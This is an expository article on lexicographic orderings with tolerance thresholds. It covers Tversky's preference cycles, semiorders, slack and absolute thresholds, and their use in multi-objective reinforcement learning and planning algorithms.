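# Tolerance Thresholds in Lexicographic Orderings: Preference Cycles, Money Pumps and Self-Revision

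## Strict priority, tolerance and Tversky's preference cycle

Under a lexicographic ordering, an agent with several objectives compares two options on the most important objective first and prefers the one that does better on it. The agent looks at the next objective only if the two options tie exactly. The name comes from dictionaries, which order words letter by letter in the same way.

Many practical versions of the rule do not require an exact tie before the lower objective decides. They set a tolerance, the largest difference on the higher objective that the agent treats as no difference, and let the lower objective decide any case within it. The psychologist Amos Tversky showed in 1969 that an agent with such a tolerance can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Engineers now build tolerances into planning and learning software, so this puzzle about human choice also applies to machine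 design.

### Ranked objectives

A parent buying a child's car seat may put crash protection first and price second. The parent takes the seat with the better crash score whatever it costs and, if the scores are equal, takes the cheaper one.

Designers of automated agents sometimes want the same structure. *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) gives the example of a planner that ranks a plan's safety above its cost. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) deals with programs that learn by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as they can. It starts from Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, which put the safety of humans above obedience and obedience above the robot's own survival. Skalse and colleagues point out that there is no straightforward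 way to combine such laws into a single reward without sometimes giving the robot an incentive to put a lesser law first. Their learners therefore receive several rewards in a fixed order. If the safety reward ranks above the performance reward, the learner looks for the best performance among the safest ways of behaving.

An option A is a pair of scores (a₁, a₂), with the more important objective first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* defines lexicographic preference for two goods: the agent prefers A to B if a₁ > b₁, or if a₁ = b₁ and a₂ > b₂. No amount of the second good makes up for any loss of the first.

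A preference here is a comparison of two options, in which the agent either strictly prefers one or is indifferent between them. The agent's menu, the set of options open to it at that moment, is often longer, and pairwise preferences help it choose from a longer menu only if they fit together. The usual test of fit is transitivity, which requires an agent that prefers A to B and B to C to also prefer A to C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) lists a separate condition for indifference, which requires an agent that is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, to also be indifferent between A and C. Most of the problems with tolerances arise because an agent can satisfy the condition on strict preference while violating the one on indifference.

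Exact lexicographic ordering satisfies both. Suppose A beats B and B beats C. Then the first score doesn't rise from A to B or from B to C. If it falls at either step, A beats C on the first objective. If it stays level at both, the second score falls at both, so A beats C on the second.

The economist Gérard Debreu showed that no utility function can represent a strict-priority, or lexicographic, ordering when the scores vary continuously. A utility function assigns a real number to each option so that better options get higher numbers. If one existed for this ordering, then for every value a of the first objective, the utilities of (a, 0) and (a, 1) would mark the ends of an interval, because (a, 1) beats (a, 0). Intervals for different values of a could not overlap, because any option with a higher first score beats every option with a lower one. Each interval would therefore contain a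 fraction that no other interval contains. This would require uncountably many fractions, one for each value of a, but there are only countably many.

The ordering is consistent, but there are too few real numbers to label its options in order. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* identifies a condition under which an agent's preferences in a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty, require a reward with two components. With finitely many options, a single number is enough, because a weighted sum with a large enough weight on the first objective reproduces the ranking.

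### Why designers add a tolerance

Exact ties are rare. Suppose a planner estimates the collision risk of one route at 0.00131 and of another at 0.00132. Under exact priority the first route wins even if it takes twice as long. Scores that vary continuously will behave like this nearly always, and a designer who has gone to the trouble of specifying a lower objective will find that it hardly ever affects what the agent does. (Coarse scores are an exception. Star ratings tie all the time.)

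Wray and colleagues object that a lexicographic order "can be too rigid", because it forbids accepting even a minimal risk in return for a large saving in cost. They let the agent fall slightly short of the best value on a higher objective in order to do better on a lower one. One of their examples is a car that can drive itself on some roads and needs a human driver on the rest. The driver cares about travel time and the effort of driving. A tired driver gives priority to roads where the car can drive itself, with no margin. A rested driver puts travel time first, perhaps with some margin so that the route can include more automatic driving. Their other example is a factory that puts quality first in the critical states of a manufacturing process and cost first elsewhere, with some leeway on cost to improve time and quality.

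Wray and Zilberstein, in *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, extend the approach to agents that can observe only part of their situation. Rustagi (2025), in the later *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, evaluates a planner of this general kind in simulation and on a mobile robot.

Measurement error is a different reason for tolerance. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes an employer who regards intelligence as far more important than experience and would like to hire the brighter of any two candidates, but knows that intelligence scores are not perfectly reliable. The employer therefore counts one candidate as brighter only if the scores differ by more than, say, 3 points, and otherwise hires the more experienced one. Tversky found such a rule especially appealing when imperfect discrimination or unreliable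 information makes the main dimension noisy.

Learned values are noisy in much the same way. The learners of Skalse and colleagues estimate how much of each reward will follow each action, and they update these estimates after every trial. Two equally safe actions will usually have slightly different estimates, and a learner with no tolerance would choose between them on that chance difference alone. Skalse and colleagues therefore count an action as good enough on a higher-priority reward if its estimate is within a small tolerance of the best. They note that an algorithm Gábor and colleagues published in 1998 amounts to theirs with the tolerance set to zero.

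These motives lead to similar rules but are different attitudes. The employer does not know which of two close candidates is brighter, while the rested driver knows that one road is slower and takes it anyway. A fixed cutoff is also a little crude for the employer. A 2-point lead on a noisy test is weak evidence, but the employer discards it entirely while giving full weight to a lead of 4. If several small leads point the same way, the employer discards each of them and then acts on their sum.

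A designer could avoid cutoffs by multiplying each objective by a weight and adding up the results. Wray and colleagues find this often too onerous in practice, because many compromises are defensible and it is hard to justify choosing one set of weights over another. A tolerance is easier to state. For example, a driver can understand and check the instruction "ignore differences in travel time of under five minutes".

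### When differences are too close to call

A tolerance can make indifference intransitive even on a single scale, with no second objective. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, began from the observation that theories of preference generally take indifference to be transitive, which would require people to discriminate perfectly between levels of utility. Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, reproduces Luce's counterexample. Suppose someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five is given 401 cups. The first contains one cube's weight of sugar and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more, so the last contains five cubes' weight. The person will be indifferent between every cup and its neighbour but will still prefer the first cup to the last.

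Luce's name for the structure behind this is a semiorder. Give each option a score u and fix a tolerance ε. The agent strictly prefers A to B exactly when

u(A) > u(B) + ε,

and if neither option leads by more than ε, the pair is too close to call.

Strict preference in a semiorder is transitive. If A leads B by more than ε and B leads C by more than ε, then A leads C by more than 2ε, so the agent prefers A to C. Being too close to call is not transitive. With scores of 2, 3 and 4 and a tolerance of 1, the agent has no strict preference between 2 and 3 or between 3 and 4, but prefers 4 to 2.

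Someone who sees only the agent's pairwise preferences, without the scores, can still test whether a single scale and a fixed tolerance could lie behind them. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved in 1958 that, for a finite set of options, this is possible exactly when the preferences meet a short list of conditions, which Suzuki sets out:

- The agent never prefers an option to itself.
- If the agent prefers A to B and C to D, it also prefers A to D or C to B. (The two leads add up to more than 2ε. Swapping the losers leaves that total unchanged, so at least one of the new leads must exceed ε.)
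- If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then for any further option D, it prefers A to D or D to C. (A and C lie more than 2ε apart, so D cannot be within ε of both.)

Under a semiorder, every finite menu therefore contains at least one option to which the agent prefers no other. With scores of 2, 3 and 4, the options scoring 3 and 4 both qualify. The agent may be unable to choose between them, but either choice is defensible. One scale with one tolerance can never produce a cycle of strict preferences, which requires a second objective.

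### Tversky's cycle

Adding a tolerance ε to strict priority gives what Tversky named a lexicographic semiorder. For each pair of options, the agent decides by the higher-priority objective if the two differ on it by more than ε, and by the lower-priority objective otherwise.

With a tolerance of 3 points, the same employer compares three applicants. Ana has an intelligence score of 120 and six years of experience, Ben has 122 and four years, and Cleo has 124 and two years. Ana and Ben are 2 points apart, so experience decides and Ana wins. Ben and Cleo are also 2 points apart, so Ben wins. Ana and Cleo are 4 points apart, which exceeds the tolerance, so Cleo wins on intelligence. The employer therefore prefers Ana to Ben, Ben to Cleo, and Cleo to Ana. (The names and figures are illustrative, but the case is Tversky's, and he says that Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes had discussed essentially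 the same example in 1955.)

Tversky's table gives scores as multiples of ε. Setting ε = 1 gives three options: x = (2, 6), y = (3, 4) and z = (4, 2).

| Pair | Gap on the first objective | Choice with a tolerance of 1 | Choice under exact priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | 1 | x, by 6 to 4 on the second objective | y, by 3 to 2 on the first |
| y and z | 1 | y, by 4 to 2 on the second objective | z, by 4 to 3 on the first |
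| x and z | 2 | z, by 4 to 2 on the first objective | z, by 4 to 2 on the first |

Under exact priority the agent ranks z over y over x. With a tolerance of 1 it prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, which is a cycle. The tolerance changes only the comparisons between neighbours. The agent now judges these by the second objective, which favours x, but still compares x with z by the first, which favours z.

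Suppose three options are labelled low, middle and high according to their first scores. Under Tversky's rule, they form a cycle only if each gap between neighbours is within the tolerance, the gap between low and high exceeds it, and the second scores run in the opposite direction to the first. If high leads middle by more than the tolerance, high beats both of the others, and if middle leads low by more than the tolerance, low loses to both. An option that wins or loses both of its comparisons cannot belong to a cycle. If low and high are within the tolerance of each other, the second objective settles all three comparisons and the agent ranks by it. The options x, y and z form a cycle for any tolerance from 1 up to, but not including, 2. Below 1 the agent ranks z over y over x, and from 2 upwards it ranks x over y over z.

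The requirement that the scores run in opposite directions is fairly easy to meet. If the agent first discards every option that another option beats on one objective and at least matches on the other, then among the remaining options a higher first score always comes with a lower second score. Any real trade-off between two objectives has this pattern, as when safer routes are slower. Whether a cycle appears then depends only on how the options are spaced along the first objective relative to the tolerance, and a designer who sets the tolerance in advance often can't control that spacing.

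No system of weights could produce the same pattern. If the agent multiplied the first score by a weight w and added the second, the total would change by w − 2 from x to y and again from y to z. The agent would rank z over y over x if w were above 2, rank x over y over z if w were below 2, and be indifferent among all three if w were exactly 2. Under the tolerance rule, the agent ignores each small step up in the first score when comparing neighboring options, but the two steps combined decide the comparison between x and z.

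The cycle does not depend on a strict ranking of the objectives either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from Schumm (1987) with three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each containing a red, a green and a blue ball. The agent finds the red ball in box 1 more attractive than the one in box 2, the green ball in box 2 more attractive than the one in box 3, and the blue ball in box 3 more attractive than the one in box 1. The agent finds every other pair of same-coloured balls equally attractive, and the boxes are otherwise equal. The agent therefore prefers box 1 to box 2, box 2 to box 3, and box 3 to box 1, although no colour takes priority over another. In both Schumm's case and Tversky's, indifference within a single respect is intransitive, and where the agent is indifferent in that respect, other respects determine the preference.

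A cycle leaves the agent without guidance when it must choose among x, y and z, because for each option there is another it prefers. It could compare two options and then compare the winner with the third. If it starts with x and y, x wins but then loses to z. If it starts with y and z, y wins but then loses to x. If it starts with z and x, z wins but then loses to y. Whoever sets the order of comparison therefore picks the result. Tversky noted this dependence on order in the case of the job applicants and thought it undesirable in a decision rule.

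### From a tolerance to a reason for change

Tversky nonetheless doubted that people who choose this way are necessarily irrational. He regarded the lexicographic semiorder as an approximation that saves effort and may generally work very well, as long as nobody has arranged the options to exploit it. He did arrange them that way in his experiments, where student volunteers showed consistent preference cycles.

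A stronger objection to tolerances is that they produce preference cycles, that these cycles make the agent exploitable, and that an exploitable agent has reason to change its choice rule. Each of these claims needs a separate test.

Tolerance can produce a preference cycle under Tversky's rule, which applies the tolerance to each pair of options separately. Designers also use absolute thresholds, which are fixed levels above which further improvement does not count, and slack, which they measure from the best value available. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes slack as specifying how much worse than optimal an objective may be, rather than simply how good it should be. The table above does not show that an agent using absolute thresholds or slack would have cyclic preferences.

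The usual argument that cyclic preferences make an agent exploitable is the money pump, a series of trades that the agent accepts one by one and that leaves it worse off than if it had refused them all. The pump works only if someone offers the trades and the agent keeps accepting them. An agent that can see where the series leads, or that can make a plan and keep to it, might stop.

An agent that is exploited because of a rule it follows has grounds to replace the rule only if it judges, by its present standards, that it would do better with a different one. Those standards include the tolerance that produced the cycle.

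## Which kinds of tolerance produce cycles

Tversky's employer compares applicants two at a time. A designer could instead have the agent compare each option with a fixed standard, or with the best option on the menu. People call all three methods thresholds or tolerances, but an agent can have a preference cycle under one and an ordinary ranking under another.

The table gives the agent's choices among x = (2, 6), y = (3, 4) and z = (4, 2) under three rules: a lexicographic semiorder with a tolerance of 1, an absolute threshold of 3, and a slack of 1.

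| Menu | Lexicographic semiorder | Absolute threshold | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | x | y | x |
| y and z | y | y | y |
| x and z | z | z | z |
| x, y and z | no best option | y | y |

### Absolute thresholds

An agent with an absolute threshold τ replaces each first score a₁ with min(a₁, τ), then applies exact priority to the new scores. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* defines the comparison this way for any number of objectives, with a threshold for each except the last. If τ is 3, z's first score drops from 4 to 3, while x's stays at 2 and y's at 3. Then y and z tie on the first objective, y beats z on the second by 4 to 2, and both beat x.

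No value of τ produces a cycle among these options. If τ is 2 or less, all three tie on the first objective and the agent ranks x over y over z. If τ is above 2 but no more than 3, the agent ranks y over z over x. If τ is above 3, it ranks z over y over x, as under exact priority. An option's capped score doesn't depend on what the agent compares it with, so the agent is using an exact lexicographic ordering of capped scores, and exact lexicographic orderings are transitive.

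An absolute threshold loosens strict priority only above τ, though. With τ at 3, the option (2.99, 100) still loses to (3, 0), so a designer who wanted a tolerance because the scores are noisy gets no help below the threshold. Above it, the agent treats scores of 3 and 300 on its most important objective as equal. This suits an objective with a natural level of "enough", such as reaching the station before the train leaves, but it suits safety less well unless someone can say how much safety is enough.

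The same paper contrasts a traveller who needs to arrive within 30 minutes with one who will accept a journey up to 20% slower than the fastest available. If a road closes, the first traveller's limit is still 30 minutes, but the second's may change because it depends on the fastest available journey.

### Slack and the rest of the menu

The traveller with the 20% limit is using slack. In the version with a fixed tolerance ε, the agent discards every option whose first score is more than ε below the highest on the menu, then picks the remaining option with the highest second score. Suppose the menu is x, y and z and the slack is 1. The highest first score is 4, so the agent discards x, which is 2 short, and keeps y, which is 1 short. It then picks y over z because y has the higher second score.

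On a menu of two, both options are within ε of the best first score exactly when their first scores are within ε of each other. Slack and the lexicographic semiorder therefore agree on every pair, so the slack agent's pairwise choices form the same cycle. The agent can still choose from any finite menu, because an option with the highest first score always survives the first step, and some survivor has the highest second score.

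The slack agent does violate contraction consistency, which requires that an option chosen from a large menu also be chosen from any smaller menu that contains it. The agent chooses y from {x, y, z} but x from {x, y}, so removing an option it did not choose changes its choice.

The switch can be explained by treating slack as an absolute threshold τ that changes with the menu and equals the best available first score minus ε. The threshold is 3 on every menu in the table that contains z, but it drops to 2 on {x, y}, which is low enough to admit x. Within any one menu the threshold is fixed, so the agent can rank the options without a cycle. The cycle appears only when choices made under different thresholds are combined.

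If no two options have the same second score, the slack agent violates contraction consistency exactly when the lexicographic semiorder cycles. Suppose one option on a menu wins all its pairwise comparisons. It must be within ε of the best first score, or it would lose to the option with that score. It is also within ε of every other survivor, so it must have beaten them on the second objective. The slack agent therefore chooses the pairwise winner whenever there is one. If there are no cycles, every menu has a pairwise winner, which remains the winner when the menu shrinks. If there is a cycle, whichever option the agent picks from a menu of the cycle's members loses to another member when only those two are available, which violates contraction consistency.

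It is less clear that a violation is a fault. Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether a pattern of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the agent's objectives, values or norms. For example, a guest who is too polite to take the largest slice of cake will take the medium slice when offered a small, a medium and a large one, but the small slice when offered only the small and the medium. These choices violate contraction consistency, but they are sensible given the guest's wish to be polite.

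Whether slack can be justified in a similar way depends on why the agent has a tolerance. Suppose the agent is willing to give up at most one unit of the safety available on a menu. Choosing x gives up two units when z is on the menu but only one when z is absent, so the agent has a reason to treat x differently on the two menus.

The employer who tolerates small differences because the intelligence test is unreliable has a weaker excuse. In the earlier example of Ana, Ben and Cleo, with a slack of 3 points, Cleo's score of 124 rules out Ana, who has 120, and the employer hires Ben. If Cleo withdraws, the employer hires Ana, the most experienced of the three. Cleo's score was evidence that Ana was not the brightest applicant, but the employer wasn't going to hire the brightest applicant anyway, and the score is no evidence of whether Ben is brighter than Ana.

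Some loss of consistency may simply reflect imperfect discrimination. In *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, Tyson (2005) derives satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough, by weakening contraction consistency. Tyson shows that this weakening is logically equivalent to dropping the assumption that decision makers fully perceive their own preferences among the available options.

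### From pairwise preferences to menus

Tversky defined his rule only for pairs of options, and slack is one of several ways to extend it to larger sets. *Choice by lexicographic semiorders* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2012) considers others. The agent could choose an option to which it prefers no other, but a cycle has no such option. It could also choose from the top cycle, which contains every option that is preferred to each of the others, either directly or through a chain of preferences, but x, y and z all belong to it.

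They settle on a procedure that eliminates options one objective at a time. Let fᵢ(s) be the score of option s on objective i, and let σ be the tolerance. (A single σ is enough, because a designer can rescale the objectives.) The agent starts with the whole menu, M₀(S) = S, and at step i it keeps

Mᵢ(S) = the options s in Mᵢ₋₁(S) for which fᵢ(s) + σ ≥ fᵢ(s′) for every s′ in Mᵢ₋₁(S).

Here the agent applies slack at every level, including the last. With a tolerance of 1, it keeps y and z after the first objective and only y after the second, because z scores 2 less than y on that objective.

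Pairwise preferences alone do not determine what the agent will choose from a larger menu. One of Manzini and Mariotti's examples has the same pairwise cycle as the table and uses three criteria. The first separates only y and z, ranking y higher. The second separates only x and y, ranking x higher. The third ranks both y and z above x. Given all three options, the agent discards z and then chooses x over y. Swapping the first two criteria leaves the pairwise preferences the same, but the agent now discards y and then chooses z over x. In the running example, the first objective separates only x and z, so the agent discards x and then chooses y over z.

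Manzini and Mariotti also work out how an observer could recognise such an agent from its choices. An ordinary maximizer satisfies a strong condition: removing any unchosen option from any menu leaves the choice unchanged. They replace it with one that they call Reducibility. In any collection of menus, there must be some pair of options A and B such that removing B never changes the choice from a menu that also contains A. (The condition applies only where the shortened menu is in the collection too.)

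In the running example, z is A and x is B. Removing x doesn't change the agent's choice from {x, y, z}, which is y, or from {x, z}, which is z. So z makes x irrelevant, even though the agent doesn't choose z from the full menu. Manzini and Mariotti compare this to a diner who ignores the steak tartare at any restaurant that also serves pizza. The diner may take pizza as a sign of an unsophisticated kitchen, whether or not they order it.

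They prove that, for a finite set of options, an agent's choices from all possible menus satisfy Reducibility exactly when some sequence of criteria with tolerances could have produced them. This rules out, for example, choosing A over B and A over C, but then choosing B from all three.

Pairwise choices are much weaker evidence. Manzini and Mariotti show that any pattern of choices from pairs, however cyclic, fits some lexicographic semiorder if the observer may invent enough criteria. Each criterion need only sort options into good, neutral and bad, where good beats bad and neutral neither beats nor loses to anything.

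Manzini and Mariotti compare their model with choosing by checklist, in which the agent goes through a list of properties and eliminates the options that lack each one in turn. On certain sets of menus, choosing by checklist is equivalent to maximizing a utility function. Their own model adds a neutral category, or grey area, to each property. On the first objective of the running example, z is good, x is bad, and y falls in the grey area. Without the grey area, y would have to count as either good or bad, and the cycle would disappear.

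### When a pairwise tolerance is safe

A designer using a lexicographic semiorder may still avoid cycles if the options are suitably spaced. If no two options have the same second score, the designer only needs to check them three at a time. Suppose there is a longer cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and so on until the last option beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle of three. If A beats C, leaving out B gives a cycle that is one option shorter. Repeating this step eventually produces a cycle of three.

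Three options that trade off the two objectives form a cycle exactly when both neighbouring pairs are near-ties on the first objective and the outer pair is not. A set of such options therefore has no cycles exactly when near-ties among them are transitive.

Near-ties are transitive when scores on the first objective fall into clusters, so that two scores are within ε of each other if they share a cluster and more than ε apart if they don't. With ε = 1, scores of 2, 2.4 and 2.9 form one cluster and scores of 5 and 5.5 form another. The agent ranks the clusters by the first objective and the options inside each cluster by the second.

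Two simpler conditions are special cases. If ε is 0, or if it is smaller than the smallest non-zero gap between first scores, then "within tolerance" just means "equal". A tolerance that small has no effect, since the second objective decides only exact ties.

Pirlot and Vincke (1992) state that combining complete preorders (rankings that allow ties) lexicographically gives another complete preorder, but combining semiorders lexicographically may not. Clusters avoid cycles because they turn the semiorder on the first objective into a ranking with ties.

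However, adding one option can merge two clusters and create a cycle. With a tolerance of 1, x and z on their own form separate clusters, and the agent prefers z. Adding y, with a first score of 3, links them because y is within tolerance of both, and the cycle appears. In this example y is a compromise between x and z, the kind of option that a good search for alternatives is likely to find.

If the first score can take any value in some range, and higher first scores always come with lower second scores, the options can't form clusters. Any tolerance ε above zero and smaller than the width of the range will produce cycles, because there are always two options whose first scores differ by slightly more than ε, with a third option between them.

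*Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (2015) reports a result by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng about agents that ignore small differences on each criterion they use. With one criterion, only indifference becomes intransitive, but with several independent criteria, strict preferences can also form cycles.

### Fixed bins

If clusters don't occur naturally, the designer can impose them by having the agent sort scores on the first objective into fixed bins. The agent treats options in the same bin as equal on that objective and uses the second objective to choose among them. An option's bin doesn't depend on what it is compared with, so the ranking is transitive, for the same reason as with an absolute threshold.

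Bins treat close scores as different when an edge falls between them. Suppose one bin runs from 2 up to but not including 4, and the next from 4 up to but not including 6. The agent treats 2 and 3.99 as equal, even though they are almost 2 apart, and treats 3.99 and 4 as different, so the option (4, 0) beats (3.99, 100). The tolerance was meant to remove this rigidity, which remains at every edge. If the scores are noisy estimates, a small error can also move an option across an edge and change the choice.

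The position of the edges is arbitrary as well. With the bins just described, x and y share a bin and z is above them, so the agent ranks z over x over y. If the designer moves every edge down by 1, y and z share a bin and x is below them, so the agent ranks y over z over x. The best option changes from z to y, although the options and the width of the bins stay the same.

If the first score varies continuously, any scheme with transitive ties must have edges, where it separates scores that are arbitrarily close together, unless it ignores the first objective entirely. If all scores within some small margin of each other tied, a chain of steps smaller than the margin would connect the lowest score to the highest, with a tie at each step. By transitivity, the lowest and highest scores would then tie too, and the first objective would have no effect. Bins at least let the designer decide where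 the edges fall.

### Gradual thresholds

A sharp cutoff seems like a plausible cause of the cycles. The agent ignores a difference of 1 but lets a difference of 1.01 determine the whole choice, so the cycles might go away if small differences counted a little and larger ones counted more.

With a single objective, an inexact cutoff does not create cycles. In *Double Threshold Digraphs*, Hamburger, McConnell and colleagues (2017) argue that someone who is unsure of the scores shouldn't apply an exact cutoff to them. They use two thresholds, t₁ and t₂. The agent has no preference between two options whose scores differ by less than t₁, prefers the higher-scoring one if they differ by more than t₂, and may or may not prefer it in between. These preferences can be intransitive, because the agent may prefer A to B and B to C but have no preference between A and C. They can't form a cycle as long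 as t₁ is above zero, since the preferred option always has the higher score and scores can't rise at every step of a cycle.

With two objectives, Tversky had a more general way to let differences count gradually. In his additive difference model, the agent takes the difference between two options on each objective, converts it into an advantage or disadvantage, and adds up the results. It prefers A to B exactly when

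φ₁(u₁(A) − u₁(B)) + φ₂(u₂(A) − u₂(B)) + … > 0.

Here uᵢ is the subjective value of an option's score on objective i, and the difference function φᵢ determines how much a difference in that value counts. Tversky requires each φᵢ to be continuous and increasing, with φᵢ(−δ) = −φᵢ(δ) so that gains and losses of the same size count equally. The lexicographic semiorder is a limiting case in which φ₁ approaches a function that is zero up to ε and then jumps.

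The more familiar method is to add up each option's subjective values and then compare the totals. Tversky illustrates the two methods with election campaigns. If each candidate appears alone and sets out a full programme, voters are more likely to form an overall view of each one. If the campaign takes one issue at a time, they are more likely to compare the candidates on each issue and add up the differences.

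Gradual difference functions can produce cycles just as sharp ones do. Take x, y and z with their scores as subjective values, and let φ₁(δ) = δ³, which rises smoothly and gives little weight to small differences, and φ₂(δ) = δ. Between x and y, y's lead of 1 on the first objective counts for 1 and x's lead of 2 on the second counts for 2, so x wins. The figures are the same between y and z, so y wins. Between x and z, z's lead of 2 on the first objective counts for 8 and x's lead of 4 on the second counts for 4, so z wins. This is the same cycle as before, and it illustrates Tversky's point that intransitivity can arise even when the agent uses all the information and lets every advantage compensate for every disadvantage.

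The cycle in this example arises because two separate leads of 1 on the first objective count for 2 in total, while a single lead of 2 counts for 8. A function that flattens out can also produce a cycle. If a lead of δ on the first objective counts for 2.5 times the square root of δ, each single step up wins by 2.5 to 2, but the double step loses by about 3.5 to 4. The agent then prefers y to x, z to y, and x to z. As long as φ₂ is proportional, avoiding cycles for all possible second scores requires a lead of 2 to count exactly twice as much as a lead of 1, and likewise for other leads.

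Tversky's theorem covers the general case. It counts only objectives on which the options can actually differ.

- With one objective, the additive difference model is always transitive.
- With two objectives, it is transitive if and only if φ₁(δ) = φ₂(tδ) for some positive number t.
- With three or more, it is transitive if and only if every difference function is linear, so that φᵢ(δ) = tᵢδ for some positive tᵢ.

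Curved functions, which the two-objective condition seems to allow, make no difference to what the agent chooses. If A leads by δ₁ on the first objective and trails by δ₂ on the second, the agent prefers A when φ₂(tδ₁) > φ₂(δ₂). Since φ₂ is increasing, this happens exactly when tδ₁ > δ₂. The agent therefore chooses as if it were maximizing the weighted sum tu₁ + u₂.

With three objectives, the proof starts by applying the two-objective condition to each pair of objectives. This shows that, after a change of units, a single function φ serves for all of them. Now suppose that leads of a and b on two objectives exactly balance a deficit of c on the third, so that φ(a) + φ(b) = φ(c) and the agent is indifferent. Suppose a′, b′ and c′ balance in the same way. If A differs from B by the first set of amounts and B differs from C by the second, transitivity makes the agent indifferent between A and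 C as well, so

φ(a + a′) + φ(b + b′) = φ(c + c′).

The deficit c that balances leads a and b is therefore pa + qb, for some constants p and q. If b is 0, the deficit must equal a, so p is 1, and by the same reasoning q is 1. So φ(a) + φ(b) = φ(a + b), and a continuous function with that property is linear.

The proof relies on indifference being transitive. Dropping this assumption, which may seem strong for an agent with a tolerance, does not prevent cycles of strict preference here. Suppose the agent is indifferent between A and B and between B and C, but strictly prefers A to C. If scores can vary continuously, a tiny improvement to B on one objective makes the agent prefer it to A, and a slightly larger improvement to C on the same objective makes the agent prefer the improved C to the improved B. If the changes are small enough, the agent still prefers A to the improved C, which completes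 the cycle.

So making the tolerance for differences gradual doesn't prevent intransitivity in general. The agent either uses a weighted sum, which has no tolerance in it, or has intransitive preferences among some options, though these may be far from the ones it actually meets. Tversky thought such failures might be very hard to find without knowing the shape of the functions. Pirlot and Bouyssou later characterized broader models that resemble his but don't use addition or subtraction, and these also allow intransitive preferences.

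The theorem does not cover exact priority, which is transitive without being a weighted sum. Under exact priority, even the smallest lead on the first objective outweighs any lead on the second. A continuous φ₁ can't represent this, because its value approaches zero as the lead does. The theorem also excludes an agent with an absolute threshold, which applies exact priority to capped scores, and an agent with fixed bins, for the same reason.

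The theorem also allows a gradual version of the absolute threshold. Linear difference functions don't restrict the subjective values, so the designer can make u₁ rise steeply up to the desired level and gently after that. Suppose first scores of 2, 3 and 4 have subjective values of 0, 5 and 6, and the second score is added unchanged. Then x totals 6, y totals 9 and z totals 8. This gives the same ranking as an absolute threshold of 3, with no cycle, and still gives some credit for improvement beyond the threshold. But the designer gives up strict priority. An option (2, 10) would total 10 and beat all three, even though its first score is no better than x's.

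## What reinforcement learners with slack compute and guarantee

So far each option has come with fixed scores. An agent that acts over many steps has to work out the scores itself, and an action's score depends on what the agent will do afterwards.

At each step of a Markov decision process, the agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to the next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy assigns an action to every state. The return of a policy is the expected sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step gives a return of 1/(1 − γ) = 100. The action value Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and then following some policy, usually the best one. With several objectives, the agent has a separate reward, return and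 action value for each, and Q₁ and Q₂ are the first and second scores.

### Capped values and slack

In 1998 Zoltán Gábor, Zsolt Kalmár and Csaba Szepesvári published an early learning algorithm for ranked objectives. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, by Alperen Tercan and Vinayak Prabhu, describes it as applying an absolute threshold to action values, so that the learner caps each action's Q₁ before comparing actions. Researchers call this thresholded Q-learning. Skalse and colleagues describe it as their own algorithm with a tolerance of zero, which fits, because the learner keeps only actions that tie exactly and any leniency comes from the cap.

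In 2019 Changjian Li and Krzysztof Czarnecki, working on urban driving, replaced the fixed thresholds with slack. Tercan and Prabhu report that they did so because the capped values introduced a bias that was especially troublesome in neural networks. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein use slack to limit side effects. Their agent has an incomplete model of the world, learns from feedback which harms the model leaves out, and is allowed to give up a little performance on its task to reduce those harms. They report that this worked in three test domains.

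### Lexicographic Value Iteration

Wray and colleagues designed a planning algorithm called Lexicographic Value Iteration for agents that already know the transition probabilities and rewards. The planner starts with the first objective alone. It assigns every state a provisional value, then repeatedly replaces each value with the best action value that the current figures imply, until the figures settle. In each state s it then keeps only the actions a for which

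Q₁(s, a) ≥ max Q₁(s, a′) − η.

The planner solves the second objective in the same way using only these actions, filters them again, and continues down the list.

The number η limits what a single action may give up. Designers care more about δ, the total that the agent may give up on the return, and the two can be far apart. Q₁ assumes that the agent will pursue the first objective perfectly from the next step on, so one action at the edge of the slack costs η. At the next step, however, the agent can use its slack again, which costs another η, discounted by γ. If it does this at every step, the cumulative loss is

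η + γη + γ²η + … = η/(1 − γ).

Wray and colleagues therefore set η = (1 − γ)δ, which keeps the total loss at or below δ from every state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 10, η is 0.1. The same reasoning applies to each lower objective with its own slack, where the loss is measured from the best value available among the actions the planner has kept.

The guarantee covers even an agent that uses its full slack at every step forever, which most agents won't do. Suppose a driver allows 10 seconds of delay on a whole journey and γ is 0.99. The planner may then lose only a tenth of a second at each junction, so it must reject a turn that adds one second, even if it would lose no more time afterwards. Tercan and Prabhu conclude that slacks small enough for the guarantee are generally too tight to reflect what users want. They add that Luis Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein noticed the same problem in 2015 and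 thought the algorithm could still be useful with larger slacks, though without the guarantee. Wray and colleagues also say that a designer can relax the bound in practice.

The planner can rank its objectives differently in different groups of states. This makes convergence harder to prove, because the values in one group depend on those in the others. Wray and colleagues prove convergence by assuming that the group with the largest error settles first and then stays fixed, as can happen when one group contains the goal. They also construct a four-state example, with no slack, in which two groups rank the objectives in opposite orders and no single set of weights singles out the planner's policy.

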